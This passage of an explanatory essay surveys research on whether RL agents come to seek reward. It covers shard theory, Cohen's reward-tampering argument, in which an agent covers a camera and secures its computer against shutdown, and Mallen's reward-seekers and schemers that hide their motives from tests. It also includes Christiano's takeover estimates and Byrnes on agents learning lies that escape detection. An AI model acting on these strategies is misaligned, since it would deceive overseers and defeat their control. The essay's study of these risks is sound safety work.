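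Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the processes differ, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that the differences make an AI's values likely to be stranger than a human's. Evolution had to work through the genome, which is far too small to specify a brain in detail. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes for being a good friend were a simple way to achieve that. A guide to lying successfully in every situation would not have fitted in the genome. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI's parameters, can store huge numbers of separate patterns of conversation, so it has less need for such shortcuts. Another supplement, *Human Values Are Contingent*, suggests that sympathy began when our ancestors used their own brains as templates for predicting other people. A language model learns to predict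 people without a similar brain to use as a template.

If shard theory is right, the argument from DNA is weaker, because the genome only had to encode rewards from which children would learn to value their friends, not friendship itself. But those rewards, and the families in which children learn, are also products of human history, and AI developers supply neither. Lifetime learning shows that RL with simple rewards can produce kindness, but not that other rewards would.

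Pope's strongest claim is that once we understand why human abilities leapt ahead, and see that the cause is absent in AI, we shouldn't cite evolution at all. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that this standard would rule out almost every historical comparison. Pope had defended it with the example of a car company run by insane space clowns, who use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers learn nothing from its explosions. He later told Mowshowitz that the example was meant to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. Mowshowitz is right about the general standard, but Pope has given a specific reason to discount the evidence here.

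Other critics revise the comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training with breeding animals. Breeders, like developers, select for the traits they want, but they can only select for traits they can recognize, which would be a problem if the animals became cleverer than the breeders. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been a huge success in evolutionary terms, because there are so many of us. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of a testable theory. They run an AI company, so they have a stake in the answer, but their objection doesn't depend on that.

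Pope claims that human learning is more informative about AI than evolution is, but he writes in a footnote that it still isn't especially informative, and that being more informative than evolution is a "stupidly low bar".

### Agents that plan, and rewards that select

Turner's restriction to model-free learning leaves out a large class of agents. Suppose the robot has a model that predicts the reward for each plan. It has never touched the button, but from watching its trainers it predicts that pressing would yield 10, against 1 for binning the trash. If it chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it presses the button. It doesn't need to press the button by accident during exploration first, because it can already predict the reward. LeCun's proposed agent works roughly this way, except that it minimizes predicted discomfort instead of maximizing predicted reward.

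*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites Gwern Branwen as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate the chance of winning where the search stops. As the search goes deeper, more lines reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the estimate, so errors in the network's estimates matter less.

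Turner still doesn't expect this kind of search to produce a reward optimizer, since the network's estimates come from past training. He thinks the key factor is probably how much of the computation is search at the time of choosing. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward with unlimited computing power, would kill us and wirehead forever, but doubts that real training leads to anything like it. Go can't settle the question because AlphaZero's reward is winning and its model of the world contains only a board, so it can't find a way to get reward without winning.

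The objection matters more for brains, because people plan and the dopamine theory includes a prediction of future reward. An animal that evaluated imagined actions as Doya proposed would be using predictions of reward to choose. Shard theorists can reply that the brain learned those predictions from things like juice and friends, and may not place a high value on an electrode it has never felt. So the disagreement is about how the predictions generalize to unfamiliar ways of getting reward, which we can't learn from the match between dopamine and TD errors.

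The argument from selection is also stronger than the version Turner refutes. He points out that if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. This holds only while all three lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a grader rewards the wrong result in 5 tasks out of 100. A policy that always does the intended task collects 95 rewards, while one that works out what the grader will accept collects 100. Training then favours the second policy, if that policy arises during training.

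Training on a wide range of tasks could add to this pressure. Solving mazes and writing sonnets require different skills, but reward follows success at both. Turner concedes that every task might therefore strengthen the aim of getting reward, while each specialized habit gains strength from only one. He answers that reward is just one of many aims that could produce the right behaviour. Formal arguments for reward-seeking are attempts to show when it would prevail over the others.

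### What Turner changed

In the 2022 essay, Turner also argued from the order in which an agent learns. Early in training it knows nothing about reward, so its first values must concern other things, such as trash. By the time it understands reward, those values give it a reason to leave the button alone. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to care about friends long before they hear of dopamine.

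Turner's argument from timing doesn't fit language models, because they read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins. In a later essay, he withdraws the argument and says he hadn't understood this in 2022. A model that already has thoughts about reward could act on them during training, and the update would strengthen them like any other thoughts. He gives two other reasons why he now thinks reward optimization is more likely. A model might imitate the stereotype of the reward-seeking AI it has read about, and developers could probably make a model prioritize reward just by telling it to.

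Turner stands by the rest of the argument. He says that most of what people call reward hacking is "specification gaming", in which a model finds an unintended way to complete a task, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. He had argued against the idea that a model would pursue the reward signal for its own sake. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* divides the term differently, into cases where RL reinforces bad behaviour that scores well and cases where a model cheats on the task in front of it. It also takes reward-seeking models more seriously than Turner does.

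Pope has remained optimistic. Oregon State University's profile of him, *The conscience of AI*, reports that he puts the probability of "pure AI doom" below 1 per cent.

Turner has also made a testable prediction. He doesn't expect anyone to publish a case in which ordinary RL, without instructions or examples telling the system to maximize reward, produces a system that chooses reward over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations. To count against him, the system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns the reward. His 2022 definition of a reward optimizer required only that the system choose reward over the task, so a model could meet that definition without making his prediction false.

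## The case that capable learners come to seek reward

Turner's argument that reward needn't become a learner's aim mostly concerns agents that don't form theories about where their reward comes from. In the 2022 paper "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne studied agents that do. They conclude that a capable enough agent would probably try to take control of the process that assigns its reward, even if its designers had measured exactly the right thing.

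### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter explain the idea in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. To set aside the problem of judging what is good, they imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives that reading as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

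Two hypotheses about reward fit everything the agent has experienced so far. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls them the distal model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test which is correct by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

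| Situation | Number on the box | Number the camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper reading "1" in the way | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

Reward always reaches the agent through the camera, so it matches the camera's number whenever the two numbers differ. The test can therefore only show that the distal model is wrong.

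Whether the test is worth running depends on how likely the agent thinks the proximal model is and how far ahead it looks. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a 1 per cent chance, and the time spent on the test loses it 0.1 of reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can use the paper to gain an extra 0.4 at every later step, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 per step. The total expected gain exceeds the loss if more than 25 steps remain. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards shouldn't run the test. If the agent gave the proximal model only one chance in a billion, it would need 250 million steps to make up the loss.

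After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all interfere, and spending more energy on defences can always reduce the risk a little. The agent's objective doesn't penalize energy use, so even cutting the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is an improvement, though people need some of that energy to grow food. Cohen's interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't overwrite the number in its own memory instead. He replied that people would notice and switch it off, so it would have to secure the computer as well.

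### Six assumptions

Cohen goes through the paper's assumptions one at a time in the interview.

| Assumption about the agent | When it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Fixed habits are enough for the task |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Designers deliberately build it otherwise, as Cohen has done in theory |
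| 3. It doesn't start out thinking the distal model far more plausible | The agent only plays chess |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it control of its reward | It can affect nothing outside a sealed room |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible | It isn't much more capable than they are |

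The argument depends heavily on the third assumption. "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler theory than one involving planet Earth and a computer that records the result, so a chess program would have no reason to consider the second theory. But an agent that works in the world already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

Designers could try to teach the agent that numbers on pieces of paper don't count by pressing a button whenever something blocks the camera, to mark that reward as false. But the proximal model would still fit with a small change, to "what the camera sees unless someone presses the button". Cohen thinks designers might be able to complicate the proximal model so much that the agent never considers it, and he would like researchers to try.

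A theorem gives some support to the first assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier proof that any nearly optimal and sufficiently general agent must know enough about its environment for someone to reconstruct an approximate model of it by querying the agent. However, an agent could model its environment well without modeling how its own reward arises.

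Other work looks for designs in which the conclusion doesn't follow. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, analyse when an agent has an incentive to tamper with its reward process and how a designer can remove it. One of Cohen's own proposals is to seal the agent in a room with a human operator and have it care only about reward it gets before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside the room.

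### Where language models fit

For present language models, the second and fourth of these assumptions fail in most training runs. A model in training usually gets its reward after an attempt is over, as a change to its parameters, so it can't see the result of an experiment and plan around it. The reward also tends to cover a single task, which leaves little time to use what an experiment reveals. In ordinary use there may be no reward at all. Cohen points out that people talking to ChatGPT can't enter rewards as they go. The fifth and sixth also fail as long as no model can take control of its reward and defend it against people.

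The first and third assumptions hold up better. A language model can reason about what a grader will accept and has read a lot about graders and computers, so the proximal model is much more familiar to it than to a chess program. The second and fourth assumptions would also become more plausible if developers built agents that kept learning from reward as they worked, as Silver and Sutton propose.

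Cohen's reply to Turner depends on this kind of learning. He imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must work out during those attempts what counts as success, so it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen calls that observation "reward". He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

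In Cohen's terminology, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is one with an overwhelming initial bias towards the hypothesis that reward comes from winning. He and Turner therefore disagree partly about words and partly about how strong such biases are in trained agents. Turner's tidying robot could acquire such a bias without considering the alternative, because its training strengthens habits and doesn't require it to explain its reward. An agent that must discover new goals while it works can't rely on habits in this way.

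### Selection without an experiment

Training could also produce a reward-seeker without any deliberate experiment. The grader described earlier gets 5 tasks in 100 wrong, so a policy of satisfying the grader earns 1 per task, while always doing the intended task earns 0.95 on average.

Even a small difference in average reward between policies compounds over rounds of training. As a simplification, suppose each round multiplies each policy's share of the model's behaviour by that policy's average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

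| Starting share of the grader-satisfying policy | Tasks the grader gets wrong | Rounds until it has half the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | About 90 |
| 1 in a million | 5 in 100 | About 270 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 460 |
| 0 | Any number | Never |

Selection can make a rare policy dominant fairly quickly, but only if the policy appears during training. Selection arguments are therefore weakest where a model doesn't happen to try the behaviour that would be rewarded.

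Cohen also responds to Turner's point that evolution didn't produce people who aim at reproduction, arguing that evolution is a slow and crude optimizer. It can test a trait only by letting real people live with it, and sperm banks haven't existed long enough to shape human motives. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on imagined cases, including ones like sperm banks, and correct it before those cases arose. That would make training better at finding policies that earn reward in unusual situations, but only to the extent that its model is accurate.

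### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turn the selection argument into a method. They treat an AI's decisions as the product of many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training strengthens. They assess a possible motive by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and working out how far pursuing that motive would lead to more influence.

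One example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. An agent that wants to write correct code tends to earn high reward, but if some of the tests are wrong, it could earn more by passing those too. Another possible motive is to raise the reward recorded in the log files. This motive gains influence if the easiest way to raise the recorded number is to pass more tests, but not if the agent edits the files without changing the reward used in training.

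An AI with any of three broad kinds of motive could do as well as possible in this setting. Fitness-seekers want influence over the AI's later behaviour, or something that closely causes that influence. Reward-seekers are the best-known example. Schemers want something that influence would help them get, such as a world with more paperclips, so they earn reward to gain that influence. The third kind is a "kludge", a collection of narrower drives and habits that together earn high reward, which might include one motive for passing tests and another for pleasing the scoring model.

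All three could behave identically in training. Mallen and colleagues suggest telling some of them apart with "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or useless behaviour.

| Kind of motive | Why it earns reward in training | Likely response to an honest test | Likely behaviour in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeker | It wants reward | Takes the offer, even if developers will then retrain it | Probably keeps doing what training would reward |
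| Schemer | Reward helps it keep influence for a later goal | Hides its motive if it recognizes the test | Seeks lasting power |
| Kludge | Its separate drives happen to fit the training tasks | Depends on which drives the test triggers | Varies widely |

Reward alone can't distinguish reward-seekers, schemers and learners driven by many separate habits, so predicting which will emerge depends on other considerations. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of drives, which favours reward-seekers and schemers. Reward-seekers are also faster than schemers, which have to work out why reward helps their real goal, though habits are faster still. One reason to expect schemers is that many different long-term goals would lead to scheming. One reader replied that the number of such goals is weak evidence without knowing which ones neural networks tend to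 learn.

Varied training should favour general motives over kludges. A model facing a new kind of task has no habit that fits, but it may be able to predict what would score well, and training then strengthens whatever made it act on that prediction. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, this requires that what the model learns in one environment carry over to others. The commenter also suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about reward may find good strategies sooner. But if developers use only a few reward functions, a kludge with one drive for each could do just as well.

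The argument also supports goals other than reward. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no extra reasoning about means, but argues that the same reasons favour a range of similar goals. An influence-seeker, for example, would turn down the reward in an honest test to keep its influence.

These differences affect how dangerous an agent would be. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on scheming, considers schemers the most frightening. He thinks agents that want reward within a training episode might also try to seize control of the process that assigns it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls fitness-seekers notably safer than classic schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

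Mallen and colleagues don't think training is certain to produce the motive that scores best. Many current models probably finish RL without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from human text. A penalty early in training might also stop a model from trying a subtler version of the same cheat later. Developers test models and retrain them before release, which selects against reward-seekers that reveal their motives but may favour schemers that don't. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, names another major omission, the possibility that a capable AI might change its motives by reflecting on them.

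### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings of their answers), has brought the worry about training for scores to a wide audience. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he and Geoffrey Hinton regard learning from human feedback as a temporary fix because it gives a model an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching it to help people. They say models are learning to game the grading.

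Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk over three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

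Christiano's numbers also reflect how fast he expects AI to improve and how poorly he thinks companies protect their models, so they don't measure how likely reward-seeking is. A takeover by schemers would fit his forecast equally well. He said in a lecture that AI systems can notice a test and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*), so testing may not settle which motive a model has.

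### What dopamine adds

If the dopamine theory is right, brains show that an intelligent learner can be trained by reward prediction errors. That makes it harder to dismiss capable reward-driven agents as a mathematical fiction. But Cohen's agent also treats its reward as an observation, forms theories about what causes it and plans accordingly, and the recordings don't show monkeys doing this. A dopamine signal could change the connections in a monkey's brain without the monkey knowing that the signal exists.

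The recorded signal is also the wrong quantity for Cohen's argument, because his agent wants reward, while dopamine seems to carry the error in predicting reward. If the agent has secured a reward of 1 at every step forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, it correctly predicts a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so its error at each step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. An agent that wanted positive prediction errors would get nothing it wanted from this guaranteed reward, and would need outcomes that kept exceeding its predictions.

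Mallen and colleagues mention a motive closer to the human case. Their "wireheader" seeks patterns of activity inside itself that training has tied to success, much as people seek happiness. It would choose to enter an experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experience one likes while nothing real happens. Schultz's recordings are equally consistent with this motive and with a desire for juice.

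## The case for studying the brain's own reward function

Schultz assumed in his experiments that monkeys find juice rewarding. Some part of the monkey's brain must determine this, and Steven Byrnes thinks the safety of future AI depends on understanding how. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who trained as a physicist, accepts that RL is central to the brain and expects developers to build AI that learns in a similar way. He argues that the goals such an AI develops will depend heavily on the reward function its programmers write, and says nobody yet knows how to write a safe one. He studies the human brain because its reward function at least sometimes produces people who care about each other.

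### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain by how its parts get their abilities. His "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90 per cent of a human brain and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. He thinks these areas learn from scratch, so their outputs are useless early in life and become useful with experience. The "steering subsystem" is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, whose circuits the genome specifies.

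The steering subsystem can act without the rest of the brain. A mouse runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, usually a bird, and the circuit for this is in its brainstem. Byrnes argues that evolution couldn't have used the visual cortex for this. The cortex may well learn to recognize birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do so, and therefore can't connect them to the circuit for running. This would explain why the brain has a second visual system in the brainstem.

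The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes supposes that squirrels and people have cortexes that run roughly similar learning algorithms, but that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards social standing. The brainstem has no concept of social standing, so it needs some way to detect when to give that reward. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors solve this problem by connecting the two subsystems.

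### Where dopamine enters

Each predictor guesses what some signal in the steering subsystem will be a fraction of a second later. One might predict the release of digestive enzymes and another goosebumps. A third predicts how good or bad the current thought or plan will turn out to be, which makes it a value function. If the steering subsystem has evidence of its own, such as food in the mouth, it overrides the guess and sends back the right answer. Otherwise it accepts the guess and sends that back as if it were correct. Using the notation of TD learning, with r for the answer in an override, the predictor's error is

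δ = r − V(s) in an override

δ = V(s′) − V(s) the rest of the time

The second line is the TD error with no reward and no discounting. Under these two rules the predictor learns to anticipate the next override, even one that is minutes away. Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of a sweater upstairs. The brainstem gets no evidence that fetching it is a good idea until the sweater is on. The person keeps going during the 30 seconds on the stairs because a predictor has learned that this kind of thought comes before warmth.

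Byrnes thinks most of the predictors are in the striatum and nearby areas, and that dopamine neurons send them correction signals. This is close to the standard theory for the value predictor, but the other predictors need their own corrections. When a mouse freezes in terror, the predictor for freezing should learn to predict it, so some dopamine neurons should fire in bursts at unpleasant events. Researchers have found neurons that do, and Byrnes thinks four of the five regions these neurons project to contain predictors of this kind.

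Byrnes's value predictor also differs from the textbook one, which adds up all future rewards. His predicts the next override. If a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second, the textbook sum is −20 for 20 seconds of pain and −40 for 40 seconds, while his prediction is about −1 in both cases. He prefers his version because he doesn't remember the longer pain as twice as bad. That reason rests on introspection, and he says he has no conclusive proof of the scheme. He has also revised its anatomy several times since 2022.

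The division into two subsystems is open to dispute as well. It resembles the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s in which a new neocortex sits on top of older emotional and reptilian layers. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers, and he thinks his two subsystems are equally ancient. The boundary between them is hard to draw, though. When a reader asked whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organized, Byrnes replied that it is a little arbitrary which side to assign a circuit that connects the two subsystems. Other researchers think evolution gives the whole brain a partly trained starting state, as Zador's emphasis on innate structure suggests. Byrnes's argument about safety could still hold if the boundary is blurred, since it requires only that some innate circuits compute reward.

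Some researchers doubt that the brain has a reward function. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield ask how a biological reward function could arise and why the value of a thing depends so much on context. They review theories in which animals instead compare their current internal state with a desired one. A reward function could imitate this by rewarding each step towards the desired state, so the two accounts may be hard to tell apart. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, still leaves open what, if anything, in people corresponds to a reward function.

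### Birdsong and spiders

Byrnes's 2021 essay *Reward Is Not Enough* is a reply to Silver and colleagues. Its first example is a young bird learning to sing. The bird should get more reward when its song sounds better. But it also has to choose between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. With a single reward for good singing, the worst singers would have the least incentive to practise. Rewarding improvement instead would discourage slow learners, who most need to keep going.

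The conflict disappears if two parts of the brain get different rewards. The part that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, and the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practising when the song is bad. Byrnes cites songbird research as evidence that this solution evolved.

Byrnes's second example is Ned, who goes camping, wakes to a scuttling sound, and opens his eyes to see a huge spider running towards him. If this experience adjusted every connection in Ned's brain to make similar experiences less likely, he might reasonably go camping less often, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognizing spiders. Perception therefore has to learn from something other than reward. Like LeCun, Byrnes thinks it learns from prediction. For the same reason, the circuits that compute reward should not learn from it, or they would learn to signal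 success whatever happened.

Byrnes complains that Silver and colleagues don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as maximizing reward, then reward was obviously enough to produce intelligence. If they mean one reward signal training one brain, the bird and the spider are evidence against them. Silver and colleagues can answer that a sophisticated RL agent may contain parts that learn by prediction, and they did allow for learned models. Byrnes accepts that version of the claim but thinks it is weaker than their title implies.

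### How evolution chooses a reward

Evolution can still explain why an animal has one reward function rather than another. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took up that question 12 years before Singh co-wrote "Reward is enough". Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework in which the reward function is itself the product of selection. The best reward function, r*, is

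r* = the r that maximizes the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the whole life of an agent in one of the environments its kind might encounter, and F(h) is the agent's fitness. The agent never observes F and learns only from the reward r.

Evolution could make r equal to fitness for a learner with unlimited foresight, but a more limited learner may do better with a different reward. Suppose that at each step a squirrel can crack a nut, eat one it has already cracked, or wander about. Its fitness is the number of nuts it eats, and eating one gives a reward of 1. A short-sighted squirrel picks whichever action brings the most reward at the next step and breaks ties at random.

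| Reward for cracking a nut | Nuts a short-sighted squirrel eats in 600 steps | Nuts a far-sighted squirrel eats in 600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 200 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

A short-sighted squirrel that gets no reward for cracking nuts has no reason to prefer cracking to wandering, and wastes a third of its time. A small reward for cracking fixes this, even though cracking alone does nothing for fitness. If the reward is too large, the squirrel starves because it never stops cracking to eat. Planning ahead doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the squirrel better at pursuing the wrong reward.

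Adam Marblestone, a former member of DeepMind's neuroscience team who now runs Convergent Research, thinks evolved rewards are the key to how people learn. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he recalls proposing in 2016 that the brain probably has many highly specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. A cost function scores a learner's mistakes, and reward with its sign reversed is one example. Marblestone credits Byrnes's two subsystems with helping explain how the brain trains itself. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Patel asked him why people learn so much more than language models do from less data. He answered that the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, not its architecture.

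Byrnes agrees that researchers neglect the subject. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he writes that a 300-page RL textbook probably spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study the cortex and basal ganglia far more than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Yet a small change to the reward can have a large effect. If a programmer swaps the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero's code, training produces a program that is very good at losing.

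Byrnes and Marblestone differ over what the brain's reward functions explain. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple reward function, perhaps with some curiosity and a drive to attend to human speech, could produce a very capable AI. He wants to understand the human reward function because it makes people care about others. A reader of his December post questioned whether rewards explain why people learn to drive so quickly. New drivers already have years of experience of the world, and engineers have spent more than a century fitting roads to human abilities.

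### A hundred ways to get it wrong

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), Byrnes tests Silver and Sutton's plan for user-adjusted rewards on their own examples. An agent meant to improve someone's fitness, but rewarded for steps recorded by a wearable tracker, could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

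Silver suggested on a podcast that an agent that took account of people's distress and happiness would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he said he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for signs of happiness could get more of them by force, or by altering the people who show them. He adds that letting users adjust the mixture of signals doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous. He imagines a network with 100 signals to combine and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit".

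Byrnes's central claim is that every mixture is dangerous, and he supports it with examples rather than a proof. The examples assume an agent able to overpower people, much as Cohen's sixth assumption does. With weaker agents, developers notice the paint shaker, change the reward and train again. Byrnes accepts that this cycle has worked well and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail when an agent can foresee developers' corrections and plan around them, for instance by hiding what it wants.

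### Lying and getting caught

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the outside world, such as game scores and human ratings. Byrnes points out that punishing an agent for lying really punishes it for getting caught, because the reward function can't respond to a lie it doesn't detect.

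Suppose a lie earns an assistant 1 unit more than an honest answer would, and developers set a penalty for each lie they catch.

| Kind of lie | Chance of getting caught | Average gain over honesty, penalty of 10 | Average gain over honesty, penalty of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clumsy | 50% | −4 | −14 |
| Careful | 5% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Very careful | 1% | +0.9 | +0.7 |

With a larger penalty, fewer lies raise the assistant's expected reward, but a lie still does whenever its chance of detection is below 1 divided by the penalty. If the assistant ever tries such lies, training strengthens them. Byrnes argues that it wouldn't necessarily learn the simpler rule of never lying, since RL programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

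Developers can also set traps, offering fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing an AI that takes them. Byrnes recommends traps as a check but doesn't think they change what an AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts but would still leave if a riot left the guards dead and the gate open. The comparison assumes that the desire to escape came before the punishment, but early penalties might keep an AI from forming such a desire at all. Byrnes admits that his basic argument isn't conclusive, because RL often fails to find strategies that would earn more reward.

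Byrnes's argument applies less directly to language models, which get most of their abilities from predicting human text. A model that learns people tend to reply kindly in some situation becomes likely to do the same. He says an RL agent doesn't absorb behaviour this way. If it watches Ahmed queue for ice cream, it learns what queuing achieves but doesn't start wanting to queue. He therefore sees today's chatbots' good manners as some evidence that they are not secretly callous, but expects more RL to dilute what they learned from people. In July 2026 he published a post titled "LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL", so he thinks most of that change is still to come.

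In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects these failures to become common again with the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language. Another reader of the December post pointed out that developers already use language models to turn written principles into rewards. That makes it easier to say what the reward is for, although the model in training may still learn to fool the model that grades it.

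### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks human social rewards avoid part of this problem because they depend on what a person is thinking. When someone thinks about a friend, learned predictors respond to the friend's imagined feelings, and the steering subsystem turns that response into reward. He compares this to interpretability, the attempt to read what is happening inside a neural network. A liar whom nobody suspects can still feel ashamed when imagining a friend's reaction, so the penalty doesn't depend on being caught.

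By the end of 2025, Byrnes had two "sketchy plans" for aligning AI, according to the outline of his review *My AGI safety research*. One starts from human social instincts, and he examines it at length in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). "Sympathy reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. "Approval reward" makes it pleasant to think that people we admire would approve of us. Both have counterparts that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights, and he would leave those counterparts out of an AI.

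Even sympathy and approval, the two good rewards, could go badly wrong. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips because that would make them feel good. Approval should counteract this by making the AI proud of respecting people's wishes, but a superintelligence that craved admiration might brainwash people into giving it. The AI would also need to care about the right beings. It might extend its sympathy too far and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, or not far enough and care about people as little as they care about bacteria.

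Byrnes worries most about what happens to good motives when one side has all the power. He notices that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, and an AI that could never get caught might lack that restraint. But he decides that he mainly feels pride in being honest, since he dislikes lying even when the other person wouldn't mind. He suspects this pride grew out of his dislike of being confused, and wonders whether programmers could produce it in an AI the same way. He admits the plan looks convoluted, and he doesn't know how strong each reward should be.

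Byrnes illustrates what a powerful group may do to a weaker one with the Europeans who killed or enslaved Native Americans and took their possessions. But most of those Europeans presumably had ordinary human social instincts, so his example also counts against relying on such instincts in an AI far more powerful than the people around it. He replies that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and if humans can't, we are doomed anyway. He accepts, however, that the same rewards might produce different behaviour in an AI because it would have neither a human body nor a human childhood.

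## Whether dopamine signals a reward prediction error

Byrnes's learned predictors, shard theory's story of the baby and the juice, and DeepMind's argument from the brain all depend on the claim that dopamine neurons drive learning about reward in the rest of the brain. Recordings alone can't establish this, because a burst of firing that accompanies learning might cause it, or both might result from a surprise registered elsewhere in the brain. To distinguish between these explanations, experimenters had to trigger the bursts themselves.

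### Stimulating the neurons

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used a blocking experiment in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats learned that they could get sugar water from a port while a certain sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light came on with the sound, and the same sugar water followed. Rats normally learn little about the light because the sound already predicts the sugar water.

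In one group of rats, the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area carried a light-sensitive protein, and a laser made them fire for a second each time the sugar arrived. If a dopamine burst works as a prediction error, the stimulation should have had the same effect as a surprisingly good reward, and the rats should have learned about the light after all. One control group got the same laser pulses but lacked the protein, and another had the protein but got the pulses between trials.

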